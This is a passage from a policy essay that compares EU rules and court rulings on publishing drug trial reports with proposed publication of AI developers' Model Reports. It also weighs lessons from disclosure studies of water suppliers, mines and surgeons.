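Drug companies have used the trade-secrets argument for years, and EU courts have tested it. To sell a new medicine across the EU, a company sends the European Medicines Agency (EMA) long reports on its clinical trials. In 2007, two Danish researchers asked for reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, saying release would harm the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who sided with them. The agency then released the reports and adopted a more open policy in 2010.

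In 2014, the agency decided to publish trial reports for new medicines without waiting for a request. A company can propose redactions but must justify them, and the agency makes the final decision. Data on individual patients remain confidential. Readers must agree not to use the reports to get a rival product approved.

PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health challenged the release of their reports under Regulation 1049/2001, the law that a journalist could use to ask for Heron's Model Report. PTC's report covered a trial of a muscular dystrophy drug, and MSD's covered studies of a flea and tick treatment. Both companies argued that the documents as a whole should be presumed confidential because they would show rivals how to win approval. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, largely agreed.

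The Court of Justice ruled against both companies on 22 January 2020. It held that the agency didn't have to presume the reports were confidential. A company that objects must identify the passages it wants withheld and explain how releasing them would harm it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. The agency had already removed some technical details from the reports, so the ruling didn't require it to release them in full.

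Drug companies have kept sending the European Medicines Agency full reports despite publication, because they can't sell a new medicine in the EU without its assessment. Publication therefore need not make reports less detailed when the regulator can refuse a product. The AI Office, however, receives Model Reports under a voluntary code and can't make a company wait for approval, so a developer could respond to publication by writing less or by leaving the code.

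Outside researchers have made good use of trial reports. In 2014, Tom Jefferson and colleagues at Cochrane reviewed the flu drug Tamiflu, which many governments had stockpiled, using full trial reports from the agency and the manufacturer. They concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A later analysis, funded indirectly by the manufacturer, was more favourable, and the dispute continued, though both sides could now argue about the evidence.

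The most practical criticism is that the agency struggled to keep up. It suspended publication for most medicines in late 2018, while Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in September 2023. Checking thousands of pages for patients' details and trade secrets takes a lot of staff time. If the AI Office had to publish edited Model Reports, it would need staff to do the same checks, and they could not spend that time reading the originals.

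Drug companies also have protection that AI developers lack. For eight years after a medicine is approved, EU law stops a rival from relying on the original company's trial data to get a copy approved. No similar rule would stop a rival from using a training method that it read about in Heron's Model Report. The 2020 rulings are therefore a better guide for the parts of an AI report that cover tests and failures, which are comparable to a drug's tests and side effects, than for the parts that explain how to build the product.

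### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

These industries most resemble AI in how managers respond to being watched. The water suppliers had long reported to officials and the mine owners' records were already online, yet both groups changed their behaviour when a new audience began to receive the information. AI companies also have managers, investors and reputations, and some have already changed their conduct after bad publicity. OpenAI, for example, responded to such publicity in September by promising disclosure rules.

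But the reductions found in these studies, such as the cut of a third, are a poor guide to how much AI companies would reduce their dangerous failures. One reason is that there are so few frontier developers that one company's bad year would change the industry average. Baker and colleagues had tens of thousands of water systems, so they could see a clear pattern even though most systems had no violations in most years. Most frontier developers also sell in both Europe and California, so researchers have no large group without a duty to publish to compare them with.

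Small numbers have one advantage, since a few specialists can read every frontier developer's safety documents. Nobody could do that for 46,900 water suppliers.

AI also lacks agreed measures of safety. American regulators set limits for more than 90 contaminants in drinking water, and mine-safety researchers count injuries per 200,000 hours of work, so readers can compare one supplier or mine with another, or with its own record last year. AI developers use different tests and definitions of danger. Counting actual harm doesn't solve this, because the worst outcomes people fear from AI are too rare to count. By contrast, a typical mine with 100 full-time workers had more than one serious injury a year.

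The speed of change in AI is a further problem. Baker and colleagues studied years when water standards were largely stable, and ended their data in 2001 because new standards after that would have made it hard to isolate the effect of publication. An AI company can replace its best model within months, and testers often have to replace their tests as well, because the old ones are too easy for the new model. Last year's record for a mine is useful for judging its tunnels this year, but Heron's record might be of very little use for judging its successor.

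The last difference is that some details about AI risks can be used to cause harm. Citations for poor mine ventilation and surgeons' death rates can't be used that way, so the studies of mines, water and surgery can't show how much harm an AI company might do by publishing too much. Chemical plants' worst-case scenarios are a closer comparison, but each describes a danger in a particular place, which helped lawmakers decide who needed to see it. A method for defeating a model's safeguards can work anywhere the model is available, and the people at risk aren't confined to one area.
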